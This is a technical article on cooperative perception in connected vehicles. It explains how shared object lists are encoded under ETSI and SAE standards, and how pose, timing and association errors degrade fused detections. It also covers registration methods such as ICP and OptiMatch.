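# Sharing detected objects between vehicles: how association and registration errors affect cooperative perception

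## How vehicles share lists of detected objects

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units use radio to share what their sensors detect. Some authors write "collective" or "collaborative" perception and mostly mean the same thing. A roadside unit is a pole or gantry with a radio and often its own cameras or laser scanners. Engineers call the radio links V2X, short for "vehicle to everything".

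Sharing detected objects helps cars because their sensors have limited range and need a clear line of sight. For example, a truck at the kerb can hide a pedestrian who is about to step out in front of it. An approaching car cannot see the pedestrian, but a car coming the other way can. At 50 km/h the approaching car travels nearly 14 m every second, so each second of earlier warning gives it that much more road in which to respond. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case at an intersection, where a building hides pedestrians from one car and another vehicle is beyond that car's sensor range.

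Sharing detected objects could make a car aware of many more of the vehicles around it. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, simulated a four-lane highway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, half of them connected. With perfect sensors but no sharing, a car was aware of about 71% of the vehicles within 50 m, and of fewer further out. With error-free sharing, it was aware of about 98% at every distance. No connected vehicle had detected the remaining 2%. The test was lenient because a vehicle counted as detected if its estimated position was within 5 m of its true position, which is more than the width of a lane.

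The receiver is the vehicle that combines its own detections with those from another vehicle or a roadside unit, called the sender. Most papers call the receiver the ego vehicle.

### Raw data, features or object lists

A sender could transmit its raw data, either camera images or the clouds of 3D points that a lidar (a laser scanner) measures. The receiver would merge these with its own data and run one detector on the result, which researchers call early fusion. Early fusion requires sending a lot of data. A lidar that records a million points a second at 16 bytes a point produces 128 Mbit/s. The *Vehicle C-ITS station profile* (2025), a specification from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium (C2C-CC) of carmakers and suppliers, sets a default rate of 6 Mbit/s on one of the European vehicle radio channels, which all vehicles within range share.

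Intermediate fusion sends features instead, the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes from raw data on the way to a detection. Features take up less room than raw data, and Mehr, Gohari and colleagues (2026), in *SimBEV2X*, rate the approach as more accurate than either alternative. They add that all the vehicles have to run the same feature-extracting network, because features from different networks follow different statistics and accuracy falls sharply when a system mixes them. One remedy is to train a separate converter for each combination of networks, but they consider this neither practical nor scalable. Rival carmakers are unlikely to ship the same network, so ordinary traffic probably won't meet the condition that the benchmark advantage depends on.

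An object list is the set of objects one vehicle reports at one moment, each with position, size, heading, speed and usually an uncertainty. Late fusion, also called object-level or high-level fusion, combines these lists after each vehicle has done its own detection. The lists are small. Neumann (2024), *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers*, a report from the German Aerospace Center, includes a complete 70-byte sample message containing one object. Even at 70 bytes per object, fifty objects sent ten times a second come to 280 kbit/s before signatures and network headers. Any detector can produce a list, whatever its sensors or software. Mohammadisarab and colleagues say the European and American standards both settled on object lists because radio spectrum is scarce.

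A detector discards information when it reduces sensor data to a list of objects. If two cars each get only a few laser points from a pedestrian, too few for either detector to report anything, the pedestrian is missing from both lists and later processing can't recover the detection. Merging the raw data might have provided enough points. Wan and colleagues add that late fusion inherits sensor noise, wrong object classes and timing errors from the earlier stages, and that it is less robust to errors in pose, meaning a vehicle's position and heading. They still find that all three kinds of sharing consistently outperform a vehicle on its own.

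### What a message contains

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, specifies the Collective Perception Message in *Collective Perception Service* (TS 103 324, 2023). The American counterpart is the Sensor Data Sharing Message, which SAE International specifies in *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (J3224, 2022). J3224 defines the message's structure, the elements that describe detected objects, and the requirements on the vehicles and roadside units that exchange it.

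A European message carries the sender's identifier, a reference time and a reference position. A sending vehicle also includes its orientation. A vehicle's reference position is the point on the ground at the centre of its front end. A receiver that mistook this point for the centre of a 4.5 m car would draw the car's outline 2.25 m too far forward. It would still place the reported objects correctly, because their positions are measured from the same point.

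Each object entry that follows must have an ID, a measurement time relative to the reference time, and a position. Velocity, acceleration, angles, dimensions, class and age are optional. Neumann's sample contains one object, which is 10 m east and 12 m north of the sender, measures 5.0 by 2.2 m, and moves east at 2 m/s and north at 1 m/s. Another sender could omit the size and velocity and still comply, but a receiver comparing the outlines of two cars would then lack the dimensions it needs.

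The sender reports each object's position as an offset to the east and north of itself. Its sensors measure how far ahead and to the side the object is, so it has to rotate these measurements using its own estimate of its heading. Any error in that estimate causes an error in the positions it sends.

A receiver has to match objects between two vehicles' lists by position, speed, size and class, because the IDs in one list are unrelated to those in the other. Each sender draws its IDs at random from 0 to 65535 and replaces all of them whenever it changes its pseudonym, which it does for privacy.

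For every component of an object's motion that a sender includes, it must also give a confidence value at the 95% level. A value of 0.20 m on the east coordinate means that the truth should lie within 0.20 m of the estimate 95 times in 100. These values alone do not describe the full uncertainty, which takes a covariance: the matrix that states how uncertain an estimate is in each direction. Its diagonal holds the variances, and the other entries record how far the errors go together. ETSI lets the sender add up to four matrices of correlations per object, from which the receiver computes

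Σ = D C D

where Σ is the covariance, C the correlation matrix and D the diagonal matrix of standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% value is 1.96 standard deviations, so the receiver has to divide by 1.96 first. A program that skips the division overstates every variance almost fourfold.

The optional correlations are worth sending because they preserve the shape of the position uncertainty. Suppose a sender detects a car farther along a road that runs north-east, with a standard deviation in position of 1.0 m along the road and 0.2 m across it. In east and north coordinates, both variances are (1.0² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.52 m², a standard deviation of 0.72 m each way, and the correlation between the east and north errors is 0.92. The receiver needs this correlation to recover the long, thin region where the car may be. Without it, the region becomes a circle that is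 too small along the road and 3.6 times too wide across it, which makes it harder to tell which lane the car is in.

Senders can also describe their sensors' fields of view and the regions where objects may be hidden, so that a receiver can tell an empty stretch of road from one the sender could not see.

### Which objects go in, and how often

At 280 kbit/s each, twenty senders would nearly fill a 6 Mbit/s channel. The European specification therefore rations what a vehicle sends. A vehicle considers sending a message at intervals between 100 ms and 1 s, and some roadside units may go down to 50 ms. Under the recommended settings it includes a car, truck or motorcycle if any of the following holds:

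- the object is new since the previous occasion;
- it has moved more than 4 m since its last inclusion;
- its speed has changed by more than 0.5 m/s;
- its direction of travel has changed by at least 4 degrees;
- a full second has passed since its last inclusion.

If a vehicle sends a message every 100 ms, a detected car moving at a steady 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in two intervals and 4.2 m in three, so it appears in every third message. A parked car appears once a second.

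A different rule applies to pedestrians, cyclists and animals. The sender includes them in a message when they are new, and after that it should include all of them together as soon as one has been absent from its messages for half a second. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in that time, which is more than their body width. ETSI notes that the receiver has to remember objects between messages and predict where they have gone. A sender may also report a group of pedestrians as a single object with a head count, so one entry can represent several people.

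The sender also applies a weak quality threshold. It scores each object from 0 to 15 by averaging three ratings, for detection confidence, detection success and how long it has known the object, and leaves out objects that score 3 or below. The success rating is already 15 on first detection, so a new false detection passes with an average of 5 even if its other two ratings are 0.

When the channel is busy, a sender that can use several channels should leave out the objects of least value to others. ETSI suggests several ways to measure that value, and most of them give an object a lower value if other vehicles have reported it recently or more reliably. The sender must therefore match its own detections with theirs, and the recommended minimum confidence for a match is only 50%. A wrong match can make the sender leave out an object that nobody else has reported. ETSI mentions a limit of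 ten omissions in a row as a possible extra rule.

SAE's approach, used in the United States, is simpler. Mohammadisarab and colleagues describe it as including every detected object. The European specification also has a setting that permits this. The receiver gets fresher lists, but the channel carries more traffic.

### Standards and vehicles in 2026

The June 2023 edition of ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* was still the latest in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue in mid-2026. In May 2024 Neumann reported that the industry did not yet consider this edition ready for production and that a version 2.2.1 was in preparation. A working group of Volkswagen, Bosch and the German Aerospace Center had encoded the same message with different compilers, the programs that turn the message definition into working code. One widely used compiler inserted a bit that another left out, which shifted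 everything after it by one place, so a decoder from one could not correctly read a message from the other. ETSI then published *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024).

In the United States, SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) sorts applications by the type and accuracy of the data they need. GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development* lists a companion to J3224, planned for publication in August 2026, that covers roadside detection of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

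There is little evidence that production cars broadcast object lists. C2C-CC's *Features* (2025) asks vehicles with suitable sensors to send perceived objects regularly, but does not make its use cases mandatory. The consortium's vehicle profile of the same date has chapters on awareness and event messages but none on collective perception. European carmakers are mainly deploying hazard warnings, according to the consortium's *Driving Trust, Interoperability and Progress of C-ITS for safety, ADAS & AD*. For example, *Now your Volvo can talk to other cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that electric Volvos can warn other cars of pedestrians and roadworks. Such warnings are useful, but they do not require a full list of objects and their uncertainties.

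Roadside units are further along, at least on test sites. Traffic Technology Today describes a trial at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test bed, in which software took pedestrian positions from video and lidar and broadcast them as J3224 messages. In China, Sony has shown roadside units that recognise hidden pedestrians and send a compact description for display in the car. *索尼在第九届进博会全球首发“语义慧行”可透视车联网预警系统* (2026), from the outlet 网通社, reports joint tests with a communication unit for commercial vehicles. The industry association 5GAA expects the newer 5G radios to begin mass deployment in commercial models between 2026 and 2029.

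### From a received list to a fused list

Once a list arrives, the receiver aligns it with its own, associates the entries and fuses them.

Alignment in time comes from the measurement times and velocities. If the object in Neumann's sample was measured 0.2 s ago, the receiver adds 0.2 s of motion to its position and gets 10.4 m east and 12.2 m north. Alignment in space is registration: finding the shift and rotation that bring the sender's objects into the receiver's coordinates. Let s and r be the reported positions of sender and receiver, o the object's offset from the sender, and ψ the receiver's heading, measured anticlockwise from east. The object's position ahead of and to the left of the receiver is

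p = R(−ψ)(s + o − r)

where R(−ψ) is a rotation by −ψ. If the sender is 60 m due north of a receiver that faces north, the sample object comes out 72.2 m ahead and 10.4 m to the right. Every quantity in the formula is an estimate, and the next step takes the result as it stands.

Association means deciding which entries in different object lists describe the same real object. A program typically computes a difference for each pair of entries and rejects any pair whose difference exceeds a threshold called the gate. With a gate of 2 m, for example, entries 3 m apart cannot match. An object that both sender and receiver detect is co-visible. Co-visible objects are common in dense traffic. In the highway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, 3.4 connected vehicles on average detected the same object.

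Fusion then combines each group of matched entries into one object, usually giving more weight to the more certain estimate, and keeps unmatched entries as separate objects. In the basic chain, a registration error changes the distances that association uses, a wrong association gives fusion the wrong inputs, and no step goes back to correct an earlier one.

### One road, two cases

A small example shows how this goes wrong. The sender is on a straight road with 3.5 m lanes and looks along it at objects 50 m ahead. Cars measure 4.5 by 1.8 m and pedestrians 0.6 by 0.6 m.

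| Object | Position from the sender | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car P | 50 m ahead, same lane | Both vehicles see it | Only the receiver sees it |
| Pedestrian | 50 m ahead, 2.5 m to the right, at the kerb | Both vehicles see them | Not present |
| Car Q | 50 m ahead, 3.5 m to the left, next lane | Not present | Only the sender sees it |

The centres of P and Q are 3.5 m apart, but their sides are only 1.7 m apart. The gap between P and the pedestrian is 1.3 m.

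Researchers often measure how well two boxes agree by their intersection over union (IoU). This is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two car boxes offset sideways by 0.9 m, half a car's width, overlap by 4.05 m² and together cover 12.15 m², so their IoU is one third. Average precision (AP), the standard detection score, combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector finds. AP@0.7 counts a box as correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.7. A car box of the right size can be about 0.32 m off sideways and still pass, while a pedestrian box can be off by only about 0.11 m.

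In case 1, the correct result is one car and one pedestrian. If the receiver has the relative pose wrong, the sender's P and pedestrian shift together. This is a common-mode error, a displacement shared by all objects in one sender's message. If it pushes the sender's P outside the gate, the true match fails and the receiver ends up with two cars where there is one. The extra car is a duplicate, which is one kind of ghost object. A ghost object is a fused object with no real object of its own.

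In case 2 the correct result is two cars, and the receiver has no co-visible object against which to check its registration. If an error moves Q far enough towards P, or if the gate is too wide, the receiver treats the two as one car. This merged object combines detections of two real objects, so the receiver's list is one car short.

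## Placing another vehicle's objects: errors of position, heading and time

The simplest way to register a received list is to trust the poses that the two vehicles report. The receiver converts each object from the sender's coordinates to world coordinates, and then from world coordinates to its own. Suppose the sender is at (s₁, s₂), where 1 stands for east and 2 for north, and has heading φ. Its sensors find an object *a* metres ahead and *b* metres to the left. Headings run anticlockwise from east, as before, so the object's position in the world is

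w₁ = s₁ + a cos φ − b sin φ

w₂ = s₂ + a sin φ + b cos φ

For a receiver at (r₁, r₂) with heading ψ, the registration formula given earlier then becomes

distance ahead = (w₁ − r₁) cos ψ + (w₂ − r₂) sin ψ

distance to the left = −(w₁ − r₁) sin ψ + (w₂ − r₂) cos ψ

A sender that follows the European standard does the first rotation itself. In the example, the pedestrian is 50 m ahead of the sender and 2.5 m to its right, on a road that runs north. A receiver 30 m behind the sender in the same lane places the pedestrian 80 m ahead and 2.5 m to the right.

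The receiver must rotate the shift between the two vehicles as well as the object's offset. The formula in *A Cooperative Perception System Robust to Localization Errors* (Song, Wen and colleagues, 2022) omits the rotation of the shift and adds the difference of the world positions directly. A program that followed it literally would treat 30 m north as 30 m to the left and put the pedestrian 50 m ahead and 27.5 m to the left. Their own program presumably includes the rotation, since their late fusion scores well when the poses are exact.

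Errors in the sender's pose enter through the first pair of equations, errors in the receiver's pose through the second pair, and detection noise through *a* and *b*. Timing matters for every quantity in the equations, because each describes one particular moment.

### How far each error moves an object

The table shows how far each error moves three objects that the sender reports.

| Error | Parked car, 50 m from the sender | Pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, 50 m away | Car at 30 m/s, 100 m away |
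|---|---|---|---|
| Position error of 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Sender's heading wrong by 1° | 0.87 m | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |
| Uncorrected delay of 100 ms | 0 | 0.14 m | 3 m |
| Detection noise | Different for each object | Different for each object | Different for each object |

A position error shifts every object by the same amount in the same direction. Only the difference s − r appears in the equations, so only the error in the sender's position relative to the receiver's matters. If both vehicles believe they are 2 m too far east, the received objects still land in the right place. If their errors are independent and equally large on average, the relative error is about 1.4 times as large as either.

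A heading error rotates the shared objects around the vehicle whose heading is wrong. Each object shifts at right angles to the line of sight from that vehicle, by its distance from the vehicle multiplied by the error in radians. In the example, a 1° error moves the pedestrian by 0.87 m if the sender's heading is wrong and by 1.40 m if the receiver's is. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026), a simulator for cooperating boats, reports a sideways shift of about 4.2 m from a 1.2° error for an object 200 m away. For a car 50 m from the sender, an error of less than 0.4° in the sender's heading uses up the 0.32 m of sideways error that AP@0.7 allows.

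Delay misplaces only moving objects, which appear at an earlier point on their path. A receiver that ignores a 100 ms delay places a fast car more than half a car's length behind its true position.

Detection noise comes from the sensors and the detector, and it varies from object to object. *A Spatial Calibration Method for Robust Cooperative Perception* (2023) plots the errors of PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, on simulated traffic. The errors roughly follow a normal distribution and are larger along the direction of travel than across it.

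### Why averaging leaves the shared error in place

The position that the receiver computes for object *j* is the sum of three terms:

computed position = true position + c + eⱼ

Here *c* is the common-mode error and eⱼ is the detection noise of object *j*. Averaging reduces the noise because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and *c* is 0.6 m, averaging over nine objects leaves 0.1 m of noise in the average. The 0.6 m remains however many objects are averaged, because it is the same for all of them.

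The receiver cannot detect this error from the sender's list alone. When it subtracts one object's position from another's, *c* cancels, so the distances between the sender's objects are correct. To detect the error, the receiver needs information from outside the list, such as an object that it can also see.

A heading error shifts far objects more than near ones, but the difference hardly matters for neighbouring objects. With a 1° error, car P and the pedestrian beside it both shift 0.87 m sideways, and their displacements differ by only 4 cm.

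### Correcting for delay

A car moving at 30 m/s travels 12 m during a 400 ms delay. Adding the object's predicted motion since the measurement, as with Neumann's sample object, corrects for this distance. The remaining error depends on how much the object has braked or turned in the meantime. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² throughout the delay, the prediction is 0.48 m too far ahead.

For a turning object, a better model assumes a constant turn rate ω. With speed *v*, direction of travel θ and age τ, the object moves by

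east: (v/ω) [sin(θ + ωτ) − sin θ]

north: (v/ω) [cos θ − cos(θ + ωτ)]

A car that takes a 25 m bend at 10 m/s turns at 0.4 radians per second. After 400 ms, a straight-line prediction is off by 0.32 m to the side, which is again all the error that AP@0.7 allows. The turn-rate model needs special handling on straight roads, where it divides by a rate close to zero. *Post-Processing Kalman Filter Application for Improving Cooperative Awareness Messages' Position Data Accuracy* (2024), whose model also includes acceleration, found that the measured rate is never exactly zero, even when a car drives straight. The program therefore has to switch to the straight-line formula when the rate falls below a chosen threshold.

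Velocity is optional in the European message, so a receiver may have to calculate it from two successive positions. *CoMET* (Sun, Huang and Cao, 2026) does this for objects from a roadside lidar by matching each object with its entry in the previous message and dividing the change in position by the time between them. This calculation amplifies noise. If each position has 0.2 m of noise and the messages are 100 ms apart, the velocity is uncertain by about 2.8 m/s, which grows to 1.1 m of position error over 400 ms. *CoMET* keeps only the part of the velocity along the object's heading, which removes the sideways part of this error.

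This kind of prediction worked well on V2X-Seq, a dataset recorded by real vehicles and roadside units. With the dataset's own corrected poses, AP@0.7 fell only from 0.706 to 0.683 as the message age rose from 0 to 400 ms. In the same study, AP@0.7 fell from 0.851 to 0.746 on OPV2V, a simulated dataset of connected vehicles, with exact poses. The loss from delay depends on the traffic and on how much the receiver relies on the sender, so the small loss on V2X-Seq is not a general result.

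Prediction also requires the two vehicles' clocks to agree. If they differ by 50 ms, a car moving at 30 m/s is placed 1.5 m from its true position. The receiver must also use its own pose from the right moment. If it drives at 50 km/h and its position estimate is 100 ms old, every received object, including parked cars, appears 1.4 m too far ahead. Predicting the objects' own motion cannot remove this common-mode error. When Sun and colleagues simulated a 100 ms error of this kind, the AP@0.7 of late fusion dropped from 0.851 to 0.708.

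### How accurate positioning is on real roads

The best evidence on ordinary cars comes from Volkswagen models that already broadcast their own position, speed and heading. Bauder, Festag and colleagues (2024), in *Data accuracy in Vehicle-to-X cooperative awareness messages*, drove a Golf 8, an ID.3 and an ID.4 around a test site in Ingolstadt and compared the messages with a reference system accurate to 1 cm. Conditions were good, with clear weather and no large buildings nearby. Speed and heading were accurate, but the median position error was 0.64 to 2.46 m along the car and 0.29 to 1.12 m across it, depending on how the car was moving. The standard for warnings of a collision with a vehicle ahead requires position accuracy of 1 m, and the one for intersection collisions requires 2 m.

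The cars sent a field describing heading accuracy but left out the one for position accuracy. A receiver would therefore have had no basis for widening its gate for a badly positioned sender.

Satellite positioning gets much worse between buildings, which block some signals and reflect others. *Real-time loosely coupled GNSS and IMU integration via Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) reports a typical three-dimensional error of 5 to 10 m for satellite-only positioning under an open sky. A satellite position was available only about 40% of the time on two loops through dense streets in Hong Kong.

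Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) compares a vehicle's satellite signals with those at a nearby fixed station. It can be accurate to centimetres, but only with a clean signal. *SeA-RVINS* (Hu and Wu, 2026) tested it on a 20 km route through Austin, Texas, about half of it among tall buildings. RTK alone had a root-mean-square horizontal error of 4.95 m. It was within 1 m only 46% of the time and was once off by 58.6 m. The paper's own system, which adds a stereo camera and inertial sensors and rejects suspicious measurements, reduced the error to 0.38 m, with 95% of positions within 0.9 m. However, several existing programs that also combined satellites, cameras and inertial sensors did worse than RTK alone on the same route.

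Other results vary just as widely. In *UrbanV2X* (2025), a stationary receiver in urban Hong Kong had an RTK error of 15.0 m, which fell to 8.4 m when a nearby roadside unit served as the reference station. *Two stage GNSS outlier detection for factor graph optimization based GNSS-RTK/INS/odometer fusion* (2025) achieved a 3D error of 1.70 m on a more open city route by combining RTK with inertial sensors and filtering out faulty satellite measurements. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey, lists an urban experiment that achieved 10 cm accuracy with satellite corrections and inertial sensing.

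A vehicle can also match its lidar scans against a detailed map. Wan, Keen and Vinel (2026) state in *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* that this method is accurate to centimetres, whereas satellite positioning errors can exceed 3 m. Somebody has to survey the roads first, usually with lidar, and the vehicle needs a sensor that can use the map. A sender's position may therefore be off by a few centimetres or several metres, depending on its equipment and the street. If a car is at the edge of its lane, a sideways error of 0.9 m is enough to place its centre in the next lane.

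There are fewer figures for heading between vehicles. *V2U4Real* (2026) compares the labels that different participants' data give for the same target. The headings differ with a standard deviation of 1.5°, both in its own recordings from a car and a drone and in V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by two cars. A heading error of 1.5° displaces an object 50 m away by 1.3 m. The figure is only a rough guide, because labelling mistakes are part of the difference and the same table lists a position spread of 48 m for V2V4Real, which is hard to believe if the unit is metres. The accurate headings of the Volkswagens suggest that a production car can do better, at least on an open site.

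### Late fusion under injected pose noise

Researchers usually test robustness in a simulator, where they know the exact poses and can add errors of a chosen size. Song and colleagues, for example, added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the sender's pose on OPV2V and scored the fused boxes with AP@0.7.

| Standard deviation of position noise | 0 | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m | 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
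| Late fusion | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Intermediate fusion (OPV2V's own method) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| No sharing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Position noise of 0.2 m cancelled the benefit of sharing object lists, and at 0.4 m the receiver would have done much better alone. Heading noise had a similar effect, with late fusion scoring 0.64 at 0.5°, 0.47 at 1° and 0.29 at 2.5°.

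The size of the boxes explains much of this. With 0.4 m of noise, the sideways error of a received car box exceeds 0.32 m about 43% of the time, and then the box fails AP@0.7 however well the sender detected the car. That alone would only waste the sender's contribution. The score drops below that of a single vehicle because Song and colleagues combined the lists with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. A confident but displaced box from the sender can therefore replace an accurate box that the receiver already had. The small rise at 1.0 m may come from boxes that have moved so far that they no longer overlap the receiver's own boxes, which then survive.

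AP@0.7 is strict, and scores fall less at a looser threshold. In one setting in *NegoCollab* (2025), as the localisation error grew, the AP@0.7 of late fusion fell from 0.743 to 0.201 and then to 0.115, while its AP@0.5 fell from 0.873 to 0.564 and then to 0.278. When AP@0.7 collapses, the receiver cannot rely on the positions in the message, but the message can still be useful. A driver who needs to know that a pedestrian is behind a truck can tolerate a box that is half a metre off.

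Intermediate fusion usually tolerates pose noise better than early or late fusion. *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, tested models trained with perfect poses on two datasets and also found that the performance of early and late fusion dropped sharply as noise grew. Boats were an exception in *MMUSV-Sim*, where late fusion was the best cooperative method under the strongest noise (1.2 m and 1.2°), although every cooperative method then performed worse than a single vessel. Pose noise in that study did more harm than delays of 200 to 600 ms.

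### Random noise and real pose error

The usual test draws a new pose error for every frame from a normal distribution centred on zero. *GeoScaffold* (2026), a typical recent example, tests noise of up to 0.6 m and 0.6° and, in separate runs, delays of up to 500 ms. Real pose errors differ from these simulated ones in their size, their distribution and how long they last.

The size of the simulated errors is the easiest problem to fix, since a tester can choose larger numbers. *M3CAD* (2025) uses standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.08 m as typical of automotive systems. The Volkswagens' median error along the road was at least six times larger.

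Real errors also include far more extreme values than a normal distribution produces. Of Hu and Wu's 4,040 RTK measurements, 46% had horizontal errors under 1 m. If the errors had followed a normal distribution centred on zero and equally wide in every direction, the root-mean-square error would have been about 1.3 m and the largest error probably under 4 m. The actual figures were 4.95 m and 58.6 m. For this reason, some positioning research, such as *Improved GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments Using a Logistic Error Model* (2026), assumes a distribution with heavier tails. A test with normal noise almost never includes a sender whose position is wrong by 20 m, although that is the case a gate or a plausibility check most needs to catch.

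The effect of an error also depends on whether it stays the same or changes ten times a second. In the stationary test in *UrbanV2X*, with the roadside reference, the average error was 8.15 m and the root-mean-square error 8.42 m, a ratio of 97%. Zero-mean normal noise would have given a ratio of at most 92%, so the receiver was probably wrong by a similar amount for much of the test. Averaging received positions over a second removes most of the noise in a standard test but almost none of an offset like this. A persistent error is easier to measure, though, because the receiver can collect evidence about it over many messages, as Sun and colleagues do with real roadside data.

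They also compared the two kinds of error in simulation. Late fusion scored 0.851 with exact poses, 0.805 with independent noise of 0.2 m and 0.2° in each frame, and 0.732 with a persistent error whose statistics they had fitted to real recordings. The persistent error lowered the score about 2.6 times as much as the independent noise, which is the mild setting of the standard test. The fitted error was probably also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of persistence.

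The simulated scenes are easier than real roads in other ways. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, note that in their simulation, roadside units have exact poses and most objects are seen by several connected vehicles. On real roads, the units' calibration is imperfect, and about 6% of vehicles on one large corridor were connected. The authors regard robustness scores from such scenes as upper bounds. They tested intermediate fusion and did not test errors in the roadside pose as well, but the same conditions would also inflate late fusion's scores.

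*Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) creates noisy copies of the true boxes for each sensor or vehicle, adding noise to each box separately, then associates and fuses them. This is a fair test of how fusion handles detection noise, but it includes no common-mode error, so a method that does well may still fail when all of one sender's boxes are shifted a metre to the left. In simulated traffic, *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) found that larger satellite positioning errors carried through to the fused objects' positions, even for objects that were associated correctly.

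## Registering two lists by the objects both vehicles see

A receiver that sees some of the same objects as the sender can measure the error shared by all positions in the sender's list. Suppose the list places two parked cars 0.8 m to the left of where the receiver's own sensors find them. The relative pose is then probably wrong by 0.8 m, and the receiver can shift the whole list 0.8 m to the right. This also corrects the positions of objects that only the sender sees, such as a pedestrian behind a truck.

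To calculate the correction, the receiver has to know which entries describe the same object. It can match entries by position, but the positions are wrong until it has registered the lists. This does little harm when the pose error is much smaller than the gaps between objects, because the nearest entry is then almost always the right one. It becomes a serious problem when the error is several metres, as can happen with satellite positioning between tall buildings.

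### The best shift and rotation for matched pairs

Suppose the receiver already has a set of correct pairs. Let xᵢ be its own position for object *i*, and yᵢ the position it computes from the sender's message and the reported poses. The least-squares solution is the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σ |xᵢ − (R yᵢ + t)|²

The receiver first subtracts the mean position of each set, x̄ or ȳ, from the positions in that set. This leaves (aᵢ, bᵢ) for the sender's objects and (cᵢ, dᵢ) for its own. The best rotation angle θ and the best shift are then

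tan θ = Σ(aᵢdᵢ − bᵢcᵢ) / Σ(aᵢcᵢ + bᵢdᵢ)

t = x̄ − R ȳ

Most papers write the rotation as a matrix, R = V D Uᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition Σ y′ᵢ x′ᵢᵀ = U Λ Vᵀ and the primes mark positions with the mean subtracted. D is the identity matrix, except that its last entry becomes −1 when the result would otherwise be a mirror image. The formula printed by Song and colleagues omits the mean subtraction and swaps U and V, so a program that copied it would rotate the list the wrong way.

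For example, a receiver sees two cars in its lane, 30 m and 70 m ahead. The sender's list places them at 30.6 m ahead and 0.5 m to the left, and at 70.6 m ahead and 1.2 m to the left. The formulas give a rotation of 1.0° to the right, followed by a shift of 0.61 m backwards and 0.04 m to the left. The sender also reports a pedestrian whom the receiver cannot see, 80.6 m ahead and 1.1 m to the right, which would put the pedestrian in the receiver's lane. After the correction, the pedestrian is 80.0 m ahead and 2.5 m to the right, at the kerb.

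The accuracy of the rotation depends on how far apart the matched objects are. If the differences between paired positions have a standard deviation of σ in each direction, the angle has a standard deviation of about σ/√(Σρᵢ²) radians, where ρᵢ is the distance of object *i* from the mean position. With σ = 0.3 m, matching two cars 40 m apart gives the angle a standard deviation of about 0.6°. Car P and the pedestrian in case 1 are only 2.5 m apart, so the standard deviation is about 10°, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. A receiver with only those two matches should estimate a shift and leave the rotation unchanged.

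In a least-squares fit, a wrong pair affects the position of every object in the list. If one pair in five is wrong by 7 m and the receiver estimates only a shift, the shift is wrong by 1.4 m.

### Matching by distance

Pairing the objects and registering the lists each depend on the other, so an early method, iterative closest point (ICP), alternates between them. Besl and McKay published it in 1992 for aligning 3D shapes. ICP pairs each received object with the nearest one in the receiver's list, computes the least-squares correction, moves the received objects, and repeats until the pairs stop changing. *Inter-vehicle object association for cooperative perception systems* (Rauch, Maier and colleagues, 2013) applied this kind of point matching to lists from different vehicles. It compared several algorithms in simulation and then ran one, Auction-ICP, in a test vehicle, where the results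 agreed with the simulation. The auction algorithm is a standard way to compute one-to-one assignments, so two received objects presumably cannot share a partner in Auction-ICP.

ICP can converge to the wrong alignment if the initial error is more than half the distance between neighbouring objects. Suppose five cars stand in a queue with their centres 7 m apart, at 20, 27, 34, 41 and 48 m ahead of the receiver. The sender's list places them 4 m too far ahead, at 24, 31, 38, 45 and 52 m. Each of the first four entries is 4 m from its true match but 3 m from the next car. With one-to-one matching and a gate of 3.5 m, those four entries match the wrong cars and the fifth matches nothing. Each matched pair is 3 m apart, so the least-squares correction moves the list another 3 m forward. The four pairs then coincide, and the algorithm stops with the list 7 m too far ahead. If the sender reported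 a pedestrian between the third and fourth cars, the receiver places that pedestrian between the fourth and fifth.

Plain ICP without a gate does slightly better. The fifth entry stays paired with the last car and pulls the list back, so the algorithm stops with an error of 5.6 m.

The receiver cannot detect the wrong alignment from the residuals, because they are small. It could count matches, since the correct alignment pairs five cars and the wrong one pairs four, but this check fails when the two vehicles see different parts of the queue. If the receiver sees the first five cars of a queue of six and the sender sees the last five, the correct alignment pairs four cars, while an alignment that is off by one car pairs five.

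Song and colleagues' method, OptiMatch, takes more care over the pairs. It proceeds as follows:

- It uses the reported poses to place the sender's objects and computes the distance from each of them to each of the receiver's.
- It adds an extra row and column with a fixed cost, called a dustbin, so that objects seen by only one vehicle can stay unmatched.
- It solves the resulting optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to distribute one set over another, and keeps a pair only if each object is the other's best match.
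- It draws a few of these pairs at random, computes the least-squares correction and counts how many of all the pairs then agree to within 0.25 m. It repeats this and keeps the correction with the highest count.

The random draws protect against a few stray mismatches. They cannot help in the queue, where all the wrong pairs agree with each other.

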